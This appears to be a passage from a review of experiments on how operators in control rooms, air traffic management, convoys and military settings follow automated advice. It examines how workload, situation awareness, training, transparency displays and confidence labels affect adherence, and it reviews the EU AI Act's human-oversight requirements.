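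Participants need to see enough wrong suggestions for this to work. Vasconcelos and colleagues usually made the AI wrong on 6 of 30 test mazes. At that rate, a participant who faced three long emergencies, as in the control-room experiment, would see an average of 0.6 wrong suggestions. A better design would use more, shorter episodes.

#### Compare people with themselves

Suppose Eva follows 80% of suggestions on average and Finn follows 40%, and Eva's workload is 20 points higher. Eva may follow more suggestions and work harder because she is more diligent. If she follows 60% in one episode and 100% in another of equal difficulty, and her workload is the same in both, following probably isn't what makes her work harder.

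With many participants and episodes, researchers can estimate the relationship from an equation such as

workload = person's usual level + difficulty of the episode + b × adherence + random variation

Here b is the change in workload associated with a change in the same person's adherence. Including each person's usual level removes the influence of stable differences between people, such as diligence. Researchers should also vary the order of the episodes so that they don't mistake tiredness for the effect of a particular emergency.

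Even then, b may not be a causal effect. Eva may follow more closely in episodes she understands better, or change how closely she follows because she is busy.

#### Randomly prompt people to follow

The most direct way to test whether following suggestions makes people work harder is to change how much they follow them. Researchers can't force participants to follow suggestions without removing their freedom to override, but they can show a prompt such as "Please use the suggested value unless you see a reason not to" in randomly chosen episodes.

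Suppose that participants follow 50% of suggestions without the prompt and 70% with it, and that their average workload is 3 points higher with it. The estimated effect of following is then

3 / (0.70 − 0.50) = 15 points per full unit of adherence

A full unit is the difference between following no suggestions and following all of them. Statisticians call this method *instrumental variable* estimation. It uses the differences in adherence caused by the random prompt, which don't depend on diligence or prior understanding.

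The estimate is valid only if the prompt affects workload solely by changing how much people follow the AI's suggestions. Because the calculation divides by 0.2, any other effect of the prompt on workload is multiplied by five. If reading the prompt and feeling watched add 2 points by themselves, following accounts for only 1 point, and the estimate falls to 5. If they add all 3 points, the effect of following is zero.

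Researchers could check this by also showing the prompt when the suggestion box is empty. If the prompt raises workload even then, following suggestions can't be the reason. They could also give the comparison group a message of the same length that isn't about advice.

Even a valid estimate would apply mainly to people who respond to the prompt. The figure of 15 also depends on the assumption that going from 0% to 20% adherence adds as much work as going from 50% to 70%. If the prompt makes people check less, the effects of more following and less checking on the workload score could cancel out.

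### How many people would it take?

Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting a relationship of a given size if it exists. For a correlation r, the approximate number of participants is

n = [(a + 0.84) / z]² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The value of a is 1.96 for a significance threshold of 0.05 and about 3.1 for 0.0019, the corrected threshold in the control-room experiment. For r = 0.4, z is about 0.424, so a study needs about 47 people at the 0.05 threshold and about 90 at the corrected one.

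Only 25 people in the control-room experiment had advice to follow. With that number, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 is about 50% at the ordinary significance threshold and about 13% at the corrected one. A link between adherence and awareness or workload could easily be real and still miss the corrected threshold. A larger study of the same kind would measure the correlation more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation was right.

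The prompt experiment would need many more people because a 3-point difference is small. If workload scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, two separate groups would need about 700 people each for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. If everyone took part both with and without the prompt, and each person's two scores correlated at 0.7, about 210 people in total would be enough.

If a more effective prompt raised adherence from 50% to 90%, an effect of 15 points per unit would produce a 6-point difference in workload, and researchers would need only a quarter as many participants. But a prompt forceful enough to do that might well add to the workload by itself.

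## Does a heavy workload make operators follow advice more or less?

Busy operators may accept whatever the recommender suggests because they have no time to check it, or ignore its suggestions because they have no time to read them. Both predictions assume that people under pressure drop whatever takes longest, so which one holds should depend on whether accepting a suggestion is quicker than doing without it.

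### Which option is quicker?

Suppose that each option costs the operator

total cost = expected loss from mistakes + w × seconds spent

where w is the value of one second of attention, which rises as other tasks pile up. In an invented plant, accepting a suggestion takes one click and 2 seconds, and loses 20 points on average through mistakes. Working out a setting by hand takes 10 seconds and loses 12. On a quiet day, with w at 0.5, accepting costs 21 and working by hand costs 17, so the operator works by hand. On a busy day, with w at 2, accepting costs 24 and working by hand costs 32, so the operator accepts.

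In another plant, following a suggestion means finding the right screen and typing in a number, which takes 10 seconds and loses 12 points. Leaving the valve as it is takes a 2-second glance and loses 20. The figures are the same as before, but following advice is now the slower option with the smaller loss, so this operator follows advice on quiet days and ignores it on busy ones.

Operators can also check a suggestion before deciding, but they will probably give this up first because it usually takes the longest. The overall adherence rate may barely change when they do. If a recommender is right 95 times in 100, an operator who checks everything might follow all 95 correct suggestions and one of the five wrong ones, for an adherence of 96%. If the operator stops checking and accepts everything, adherence rises by only 4 points, to 100%, but the share of wrong suggestions followed rises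 from 20% to 100%.

### Directing fighters on a busy screen

*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, tested whether task load changes how much people use automation they distrust. The 40 participants, mostly graduate students there, acted as a weapons director aboard a radar aircraft, who sends friendly planes to intercept enemy ones. Software recommended which plane to send where. Participants could accept one recommendation with a single click, or all the current ones with a single menu item. Directing a plane by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning.

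Daly varied two things, with ten people in each combination. In the high-load version, participants had about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with. Half of the participants also read that an enemy had attacked the computer system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. These are the average shares of recommendations that they accepted:

| | Low task load | High task load |
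|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 84% |
| Warning of unreliable recommendations | 42% | 62% |

Among people who had read the warning, the busier group accepted 20 percentage points more of the system's recommendations than the less busy group. They didn't trust the system more, with an average trust of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.5 for the less busy group. They apparently used recommendations they doubted because directing every plane by hand would have taken too long.

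Without the warning, task load made almost no difference to how often operators accepted recommendations. Both groups accepted more than four fifths of them, which left little room for an increase. Daly didn't measure whether the busier group checked the recommendations less.

Daly concluded that task load changes the relationship between trust and use, but the evidence is slightly weaker than the thesis implies. Daly compared the groups in pairs and found a significant difference in one pair (20 points) but not in the other (2 points). The conclusion depends on whether those two differences differ from each other. The averages and error variance in the thesis give a p-value of about 0.055 for that comparison, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 20-point difference itself is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 33 points.

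Part of the rise in the acceptance rate could also come from the menu's "accept all" item. More aircraft presumably meant more recommendations on the screen at once, so each use of the item would have accepted more of them.

Accepting more advice was not necessarily a mistake. Daly could not corrupt the recommendations, so the warning was false and the advice was as good as before. In a real attack, an operator who accepted advice at the same rate could do a lot of harm.

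An earlier simulation by Fields (2001), which Daly describes, suggests why some operators don't check information. Participants could contact another source to verify suspicious information, but some later said they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten that they could.

### The FAA's rerouting experiment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied a similar question using a simplified version of the job of traffic managers, who steer streams of flights around storms and congestion. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, recruited 16 volunteers with no experience of the job. In each scenario, bad weather blocked the planned route of five flights, and the participant had four minutes to choose among six alternative routes for each flight. Every route had a score based on weather, congestion and delay.

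Accepting a recommended route was much quicker than replacing it. Participants had to select a route and wait three seconds to see its details, but a recommended route's details were shown from the start. With one recommendation per flight, looking up the other five routes for all five flights meant 75 seconds of waiting, nearly a third of the available time.

Woroch and colleagues varied four things:

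- *Workload.* Participants also had to report overcrowded sectors and deal with messages. Each of these side tasks required 4 responses in the low-workload scenarios and 10 in the high-workload ones.
- *Reliability.* When a reliable tool recommended one route, it was the best one for four of the five flights. An unreliable tool never recommended the best route.
- *Number of recommendations.* The tool recommended one route or three, and in two of the ten scenarios it recommended none.
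- *Training.* Half of the participants learned how to tell in advance whether the tool would be reliable in a given scenario.

The heavier workload and the unreliable tool each lowered rerouting scores, and scores were lowest when the two were combined. Unreliability lowered scores more when participants were busy (interaction p = 0.018). This suggests that busy participants relied on the tool, because its quality should have mattered less if they had ignored it. The interaction is the experiment's best behavioural evidence on how workload affects reliance on advice.

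This has to be inferred because Woroch and colleagues don't report how often people chose a recommended route. Instead, they report how much participants thought they relied on the tool, rated from 1 to 10 after each flight. The average ratings were 5.14 under low workload and 5.16 under high workload, a difference they call statistically significant (p = 0.036). These figures are questionable because, with 16 people, a difference of 0.02 could reach significance only if nearly everyone gave almost identical average ratings in both conditions.

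One of the figures is probably a misprint. Reliance averaged 4.11 with the unreliable tool and 6.48 with the reliable one, or 5.30 overall. The two workload figures cover the same scenarios, so they should also average 5.30, but they average 5.15. If the other three figures are right, the high-workload figure should be about 5.45. The effect of workload would then be about 0.3 points, still small compared with the 2.4-point effect of reliability.

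At the end of the experiment, the same people rated how likely they had been to use a suggestion when busy and when not busy. The averages were 6.63 when busy and 4.75 when not, a much larger difference than in the flight-by-flight ratings. Perhaps they answered according to what seemed sensible, or remembered a few hectic moments best. A researcher who had used only the final questionnaire would have found a far stronger effect of workload.

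The trained group scored higher than the untrained group under high workload, but the two groups scored similarly under low workload. Trained participants also reported adjusting their reliance to the tool's reliability much more than untrained participants did. Knowing beforehand when to trust the tool gave them an easier alternative to checking each route, so a heavy workload doesn't have to make people follow good and bad advice alike.

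Participants' ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort rose more steeply with workload when the tool made one recommendation than when it made three. This is probably because three recommendations put the details of three routes on the screen without any waiting. Woroch and colleagues, however, suggest that three recommendations would burden a busy person more than one when they compare the tool to a navigation app for drivers. Scores were better with one recommendation when the tool was reliable. When it was unreliable, the difference between one and three wasn't statistically significant, although the report recommends offering several options in that case.

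Both experiments support the prediction that busy people follow advice more, in tasks where following it saved time. Neither varied how much effort it took to accept advice, so they don't directly test the rule about the quicker option. The participants in both were new to the task. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to behave differently because, when busy, they may fall back on solutions that worked before if using the tool takes more steps.

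### Trust can fall while following rises

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, studied 126 people who received suggestions from an automated aid and from a human. As workload increased, people trusted the automated aid less. This seems at first to support the opposite prediction, that busy people follow advice less.

Daly's results show that people's trust in a system doesn't always match how much they use it. Trust and use correlated fairly strongly, at 0.68, across all 40 participants. Yet the busy group that had read the warning reported the lowest trust of the four groups and still accepted more recommendations than the less busy group with the same warning, perhaps because they had no time to do anything else.

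### When the advice is the workload

Software in hospitals and clinics shows doctors warnings and reminders, such as alerts about possible drug interactions. Doctors override many of them, and researchers call this loss of responsiveness *alert fatigue*. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study by Ancker and colleagues (2017) as evidence that receiving many recommendations makes clinicians accept a substantially smaller share of them.

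The number of alerts per patient is a different kind of workload from extra aircraft or extra messages. A doctor who sees 30 patients in a day and gets one alert for each has the same number of alerts as a doctor who sees 10 patients and gets three for each. The first doctor has less time for everything, while the second is interrupted more often during each visit. If only the number of alerts per patient reduces acceptance, removing unnecessary alerts will help but hiring more doctors won't.

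Repeated alerts also make acceptance rates harder to interpret. Suppose a doctor overrides a warning because the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, and the same warning appears at the next nine visits. The log then contains ten overrides, but the doctor made only one real decision. Acceptance of repeated alerts should be low even on a quiet day, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that the doctor is overloaded or has stopped reading the alerts.

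An alert also differs from the FAA's recommended routes because it doesn't save the operator time. Traffic managers had to choose a route anyway, and the tool offered one, but a doctor who gets a warning about a prescription has already decided what to prescribe. Dismissing the warning takes a click, while acting on it means reconsidering the prescription, so time pressure should make doctors less likely to follow it.

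In an online experiment on personal finance decisions, Wolczynski and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted the AI's advice less as they made more decisions, even though the advice was always appropriate and they never learned whether it had been right. The researchers attribute this decline to the accumulating effort participants spent weighing each recommendation against their own judgement. That fits the prediction that people ignore advice when reading it takes a lot of effort. But the decline could also reflect boredom or growing confidence, and the experiment didn't give participants any other work.

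The same recommender can give some advice that saves operators work and some that adds to it. In the control-room experiment, the AI's short procedure could save time, but its exact control values were laborious to follow once there were many alarms. A single adherence score for the whole system would combine advice that operators may be more likely to use under pressure with advice they may abandon.

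### Reading a correlation between adherence and workload

Even if a heavy workload makes operators follow advice more, those who follow it closely will not necessarily report a higher workload, because following advice can itself reduce the workload.

Workload and following advice can be negatively correlated even when a heavier load makes operators follow more, because accepting the advice can itself reduce workload. Suppose that ten operators each deal with one alarm and ten others each deal with two. A second alarm adds 30 points to an operator's workload, and accepting the advice takes off 20. With one alarm, four operators accept and have a workload of 30, while the other six have 50. With two alarms, six accept and have a workload of 60, while the other four have 80. The second alarm raises the share who follow from 40% to 60%, but the average workload across both groups is 48 for those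 who follow and 62 for those who don't.

The FAA's training comparison is consistent with this. Trained participants rated themselves more likely to use the suggestions than untrained participants did (6.56 compared with 4.81). They also rated the task less physically demanding (2.77 compared with 5.61), possibly because they spent less effort clicking through alternatives. They rated overall workload lower too (6.25 compared with 7.13), but with eight people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Training may also have made the work easier in ways unrelated to following the suggestions.

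Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by measuring the load they impose, such as the number of alarms or messages, separately from the load people report. Only the imposed load is fixed before the operator decides whether to follow the advice. In the control-room experiment by Abbas and colleagues, everyone in the AI group faced the same three emergencies, so differences in their reported workload came from how they experienced and handled the work. A correlation between reported workload and adherence in that group, whether positive or negative, would not show that pressure changes how often people follow advice.

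## When does following advice reduce awareness?

An operator who is too busy to check a suggestion may set a valve correctly by following it and still lose track of what the plant is doing. This can also happen when the workload is light, if the suggestions have been right for so long that checking them no longer seems worthwhile.

### How operators lose awareness

Suppose an operator at the methanol tank used to check the pressure every minute and now waits for the suggestion box instead. The operator first loses the raw information. The pressure may have been falling for five minutes, but the operator hasn't looked at the trend.

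Operators who follow advice also stop working out the answer themselves. To choose a nitrogen flow unaided, they have to think about the pressure, the pump and the supply, but they can skip this if they copy 5.6 from the screen. People generally remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read.

Neither loss matters much while the advice is right. When it is wrong, the operator has to notice the error, diagnose the fault and correct it. In a hypothetical case, a tank becomes dangerous six minutes after a wrong suggestion appears, diagnosis takes three minutes and correction takes one. An operator who checks the trend immediately finishes at minute four, but an equally skilled operator who follows the suggestion and notices nothing until an alarm sounds at minute three finishes at minute seven, a minute too late.

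Researchers call an operator in this position *out of the loop*. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites an early demonstration by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in which an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning) helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Rated workload did not differ significantly between the levels of automation, so people can lose awareness without the work feeling any easier.

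Less awareness of one part of a plant isn't always bad. If the suggestion box handles the tank while the operator deals with a fault in the reactor, the operator will know less about the tank and more about the reactor. That may be a good trade as long as the suggestions for the tank are right.

### Following after checking, and following instead of checking

Greta and Hugo each receive 20 correct suggestions and follow them all. Greta opens the tank display each time and compares the pressure trend with the stated cause. Hugo just types in the suggested number. Both have 100% adherence, but only Greta could say what the pressure was.

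The 21st suggestion is wrong because a pressure sensor is stuck. Greta notices that the reading hasn't moved even though the pump is running, and overrides the suggestion. Hugo follows it, so his logged adherence stays at 100% while Greta's drops to 95%.

What matters for awareness is therefore mostly what the operator does before following, and a record of valve settings doesn't show that.

### The evidence for a trade-off

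Automation can do a small or large part of an operator's job. At the methanol tank, it could sound an alarm, identify the cause, suggest a nitrogen flow or set the valve itself. Researchers use the term *degree of automation* for how much of the job it does.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Its researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, and again by how people performed, counting only statistically significant differences. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. These are the averages:

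| As automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The researchers called this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, describes the effect as a trade-off. More automation improves performance and reduces workload in normal operation, but makes performance worse when the automation fails, because operators have lost awareness.

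Only the benefit in normal operation is well established. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four. The p-value for awareness comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, it would be about 0.10. The rankings also don't measure how large the changes were.

The awareness result also depends to some extent on assuming the link between following and awareness that this section examines. Along with tests such as SAGAT and ratings such as SART, the meta-analysis counted certain errors as signs of low awareness, including following wrong advice. But a person can know the state of the plant well and still defer to a wrong suggestion, perhaps because the program was right the last few times they disagreed.

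One of the two exceptions was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which rated workload and awareness both rose with the degree of automation. The claim about close followers at the simulated formaldehyde plant also combines higher workload with higher awareness, but the 1999 experiment varied how much the automation did, not how closely people followed it.

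The trade-off looked strongest in the six experiments that compared automation that only helped people understand the situation with automation that also helped them choose an action. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and the average tau for that measure was −0.90. This would be worrying for recommenders, which help people choose an action, but two experiments are weak evidence.

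"Failure" here also meant the automation broke down completely and people had to take over manually. When a suggestion box goes blank, the operator at least knows something is wrong.

### Does the trade-off hold for expert operators?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) thought the evidence for complex work was weak, and tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and doubted that researchers could use experimental data to predict how people would perform in any reasonably complex system.

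The operators used a computerised procedure system while testing the plant's pressure relief system. They worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Their performance didn't get significantly worse at higher degrees of automation, and their awareness improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

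In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the valve broke while the procedure system kept working. One would expect a working aid to help operators deal with a broken valve, so a proper test would have had the procedure system break down or suggest a wrong step.

They also object to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which is what the lumberjack model predicts.

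The first objection seems the most serious for recommenders, because the dangerous case is an operator following wrong advice, and the nuclear crews apparently received no wrong advice. Still, the experiment is some evidence that experts can handle a plant fault while automation is helping them. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few professionals and consider it an open question whether the trade-off applies to real work. The dispute has since widened to include what should count as an automation failure.

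### Wrong route advice for a convoy

Wright and colleagues tested what people do when a system keeps running but gives wrong advice. In their first experiment, 60 people (average age 21) each supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one unmanned ground vehicle and one drone. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and messages from a commander confirmed a danger or reported that it had passed.

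A program called RoboLeader proposed 18 detours over three half-hour missions, six of which were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong suggestions from the commander's messages, for instance when the original route was safe again. They also had to spot threats on the vehicles' cameras and answer questions from the commander, which served as the awareness test.

Three groups of 20 saw different amounts of RoboLeader's reasoning. The first saw only the suggested detour. The second also saw the reason for it. The third saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one or six hours.

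| Average per participant | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Share of all suggestions accepted | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Awareness: perception | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Awareness: understanding | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
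| Awareness: anticipation | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |

(The shares of all suggestions accepted follow from the two rows above them.)

The group that followed RoboLeader least made the most correct decisions. Its advantage over the suggestion-only group was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), but it clearly accepted fewer wrong suggestions than either other group. Participants could compare RoboLeader's reason with the commander's message, much as people in the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues could trace the highlighted path.

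Participants who saw suggestions without a reason accepted the wrong ones about half the time. Eight of the 60 participants accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight were in the suggestion-only group.

It is less clear why adding the age of the information made people accept more wrong suggestions again. Wright and colleagues' explanation that the age was ambiguous fits the results better than their earlier prediction that it would overload people. A participant who reads that a report is six hours old still has to guess whether it is out of date. NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did pupil size or eye fixations among the 36 people with complete eye-tracking data.

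The groups' awareness scores didn't match their decisions. The group that caught the most wrong suggestions had the lowest perception score, significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the age of the information. Understanding didn't differ significantly between the groups. Anticipation tended to improve as participants saw more of the reasoning, but the overall difference between the groups wasn't significant. Perhaps participants could reject a bad detour by reading one relevant message, whatever else they knew about their surroundings. If so, a general awareness score may be a poor predictor of whether operators will catch a particular error.

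The group that caught the most errors also rated RoboLeader the least usable and reported the least trust in it, although for trust only the difference from the third group was significant. A plant that chose a display by asking operators which they liked would probably not have picked the one that worked best here.

This experiment can't show whether having RoboLeader reduced awareness, because every participant had it. In the control-room experiment, which did have a group without AI, the AI-supported group scored lower on the awareness questions.

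In the second RoboLeader experiment, participants also had information about the proposed detour, and showing them RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions. The more ambiguous display again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants decided faster and performed worse. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment. Participants may have needed RoboLeader's reasons less because they could compare the two routes themselves.

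### Do trained people check more?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier half of the ten rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

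In those easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages apparently include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

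Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They interpret this as a reluctance to trust algorithms that training had not reduced, but it seems much more likely that many of these participants already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so these trials would have counted as rejections. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so if all the counted rejections were real, cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten right suggestions.

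The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not be the cause. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have nothing to check the advice against. The adjustment for practice scores helps, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time young people had more experience with AI. They acknowledge they can't prove training made the difference. They didn't measure workload or situation awareness, so the study can't show whether the cadets were more alert or just better at recognising aircraft.

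Accurate advice may discourage operators from checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose recommender is wrong once a month gets very little practice at catching its mistakes.

### What the law asks of the person in charge

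Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
- interpret its output correctly;
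- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Another article requires the organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. For AI in products already covered by certain other EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. The 2027 date could apply to a recommender in a grid control room if it counts as a safety component.

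The ability to override doesn't ensure that operators reject wrong suggestions, though it is the easiest of these requirements to build, since it can be a single button. In the RoboLeader experiment, every participant could reject a detour with a click, and the simulation paused until they had decided. The suggestion-only group still accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions.

An override button helps only operators who already disagree with the suggestion, and they need to know something about the plant that the recommender has missed or got wrong to have a good reason to disagree. An operator who overrides without that knowledge may well replace a correct setting with a wrong one.

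An operator can remember everything from a course on automation bias and still not know that the pressure in the methanol tank is falling. A more direct test of operators' awareness of the plant would be to give them a few wrong suggestions in a simulator, count how many they catch and ask them what was happening in the tank at the time.

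## Does showing the reasons or the context behind advice help?

A better display might give operators the knowledge they need to reject a wrong suggestion. *Transparency* means showing a system's reasoning, uncertainty or expected outcomes along with its advice. For example, the suggestion box at the methanol tank could show the readings behind the diagnosis, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, or the likely pressure ten minutes after the operator enters the suggested flow.

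Showing the reasons or context behind advice might help operators catch errors. But it also gives them more to read, and a detailed display can make wrong advice look well founded. So the questions to ask about an experiment on transparency are whether people followed correct advice more often, followed wrong advice less often, reported a higher workload, and understood the situation better.

### Showing how the system reached its advice

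In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone and a boat, for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The screen showed how much each factor counted on that mission, and map symbols marked conditions, such as rain, that could change a vehicle's figures. A program called the Recommender named one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B.

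On 100 missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. On the other 100, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of the calculation. The rain symbol was missing from the graph if the Recommender had left out the rain, and the graph contained the wrong number if it had miscalculated the rain's effect. Participants could find either error by comparing the graph with the map.

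| | Less transparent | More transparent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice followed | 28% | 27% | not significant |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Rated workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |

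One of the paper's tables swaps the two figures for right advice, but its more detailed table and its text match the order here. The effect size is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in a measure that the display accounts for once other known influences are removed. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

The fuller display made people faster, lowered their workload a little and led them to accept more right advice, but it did not help them reject wrong advice. Discrimination, measured by d′, still improved because d′ depends on both rates, and the rate of accepting right advice rose. A plant manager who read only that transparency "improved discrimination" might not realize that these participants caught no more errors with the fuller display.

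Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not study the extra information closely enough to check the advice. The errors were also easy to miss, because participants had to notice that a symbol was absent while a green border drew their attention to the vehicle the Recommender rated better.

The rates in the table imply that participants chose the better vehicle on 82.5% of missions with the less transparent display and 86.5% with the fuller one. In 20 earlier practice missions without any advice, they chose it about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds per mission. Advice with little reasoning therefore saved time but apparently did not improve accuracy. This comparison is rough and probably favors the advice, because the practice missions came first.

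The fuller display also raised overall adherence, from about 72% to 75%, while lowering workload. In the control-room experiment, higher adherence reportedly went with higher workload. The two results don't contradict each other, since the graphs may have made the task easier and the advice more acceptable at the same time, but they show that adherence and workload don't have to rise together.

Related experiments have had mixed results on whether transparency helps people recognize wrong advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Before each block of trials, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the advice would be. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice only when they had been told its reliability was low. Perhaps people use the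 reasons to check advice only when they expect errors.

Reviews of this research are more favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite three, including a systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues, as evidence that transparency can improve the use of advice without slowing people down or raising their workload. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency came with better situation awareness and greater dependence on automation, which helps only when the advice is right. Pharmer and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis in their paper on ship collisions, but they describe transparency's effect on accuracy as large in one place and small to medium in another.

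### Showing how confident the system is

In the vehicle experiment, participants who saw how confident the Recommender was did no better or worse on any measure than those who didn't. Of the 131 participants, 67 saw a label rating the Recommender "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and 64 saw no label. Those who saw the labels had learned in training that they meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was accurate.

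Operators did pay attention to the labels. They followed right advice 87% of the time when the label was "somewhat confident" and 91% when it was "highly confident". For wrong advice, the figures were 26% and 36%. With the "somewhat confident" label, they also took about 1.7 seconds longer over correct decisions and rated their workload about 0.3 points higher. Each label was used in half the missions, so the extra caution with one roughly balanced the extra trust with the other.

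A confidence label can show an operator which suggestions are more likely to be wrong, but not what is wrong with them. Advice labelled "highly confident" was still wrong one time in ten, and participants were least likely to catch those errors.

Pharmer and colleagues tested numerical ratings in their second ship experiment, in which half of the 56 students saw a percentage next to each recommended turn. Students with the percentage followed right advice about as often as those without it (76% versus 75%) and wrong advice more often (61% versus 51%), but neither difference was statistically significant. Trust and passing distance didn't differ significantly either. The experiment didn't measure workload or situation awareness.

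The rating depended on how hard the problem was. A problem was hard when turning left or right would lead to almost the same passing distance, making it difficult to see which was better.

| Problem | Turn trials | Displayed confidence | Advice right | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

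(The last column combines students with and without the rating.) Students depended on the aid less when problems were harder, although the researchers had expected them to depend on it more. Some of this decrease occurred because a larger share of the advice on harder problems was wrong. But students also followed correct advice less often on hard problems than on easy and medium ones, where they followed it about equally often. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that students learned from the feedback after each trial that the aid made more mistakes on hard problems, and so trusted it less there. They also suspect that students were overconfident about solving those problems themselves.

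The ratings were also not very informative. They ranged over only 15 percentage points, while the aid's actual accuracy ranged over 42 points. On easy problems, a student might see a 75% rating for advice that was never wrong. Both groups received feedback, so students without the rating had much the same chance to learn when the aid tended to fail. The experiment is therefore fair evidence against this display but weaker evidence against confidence ratings in general.

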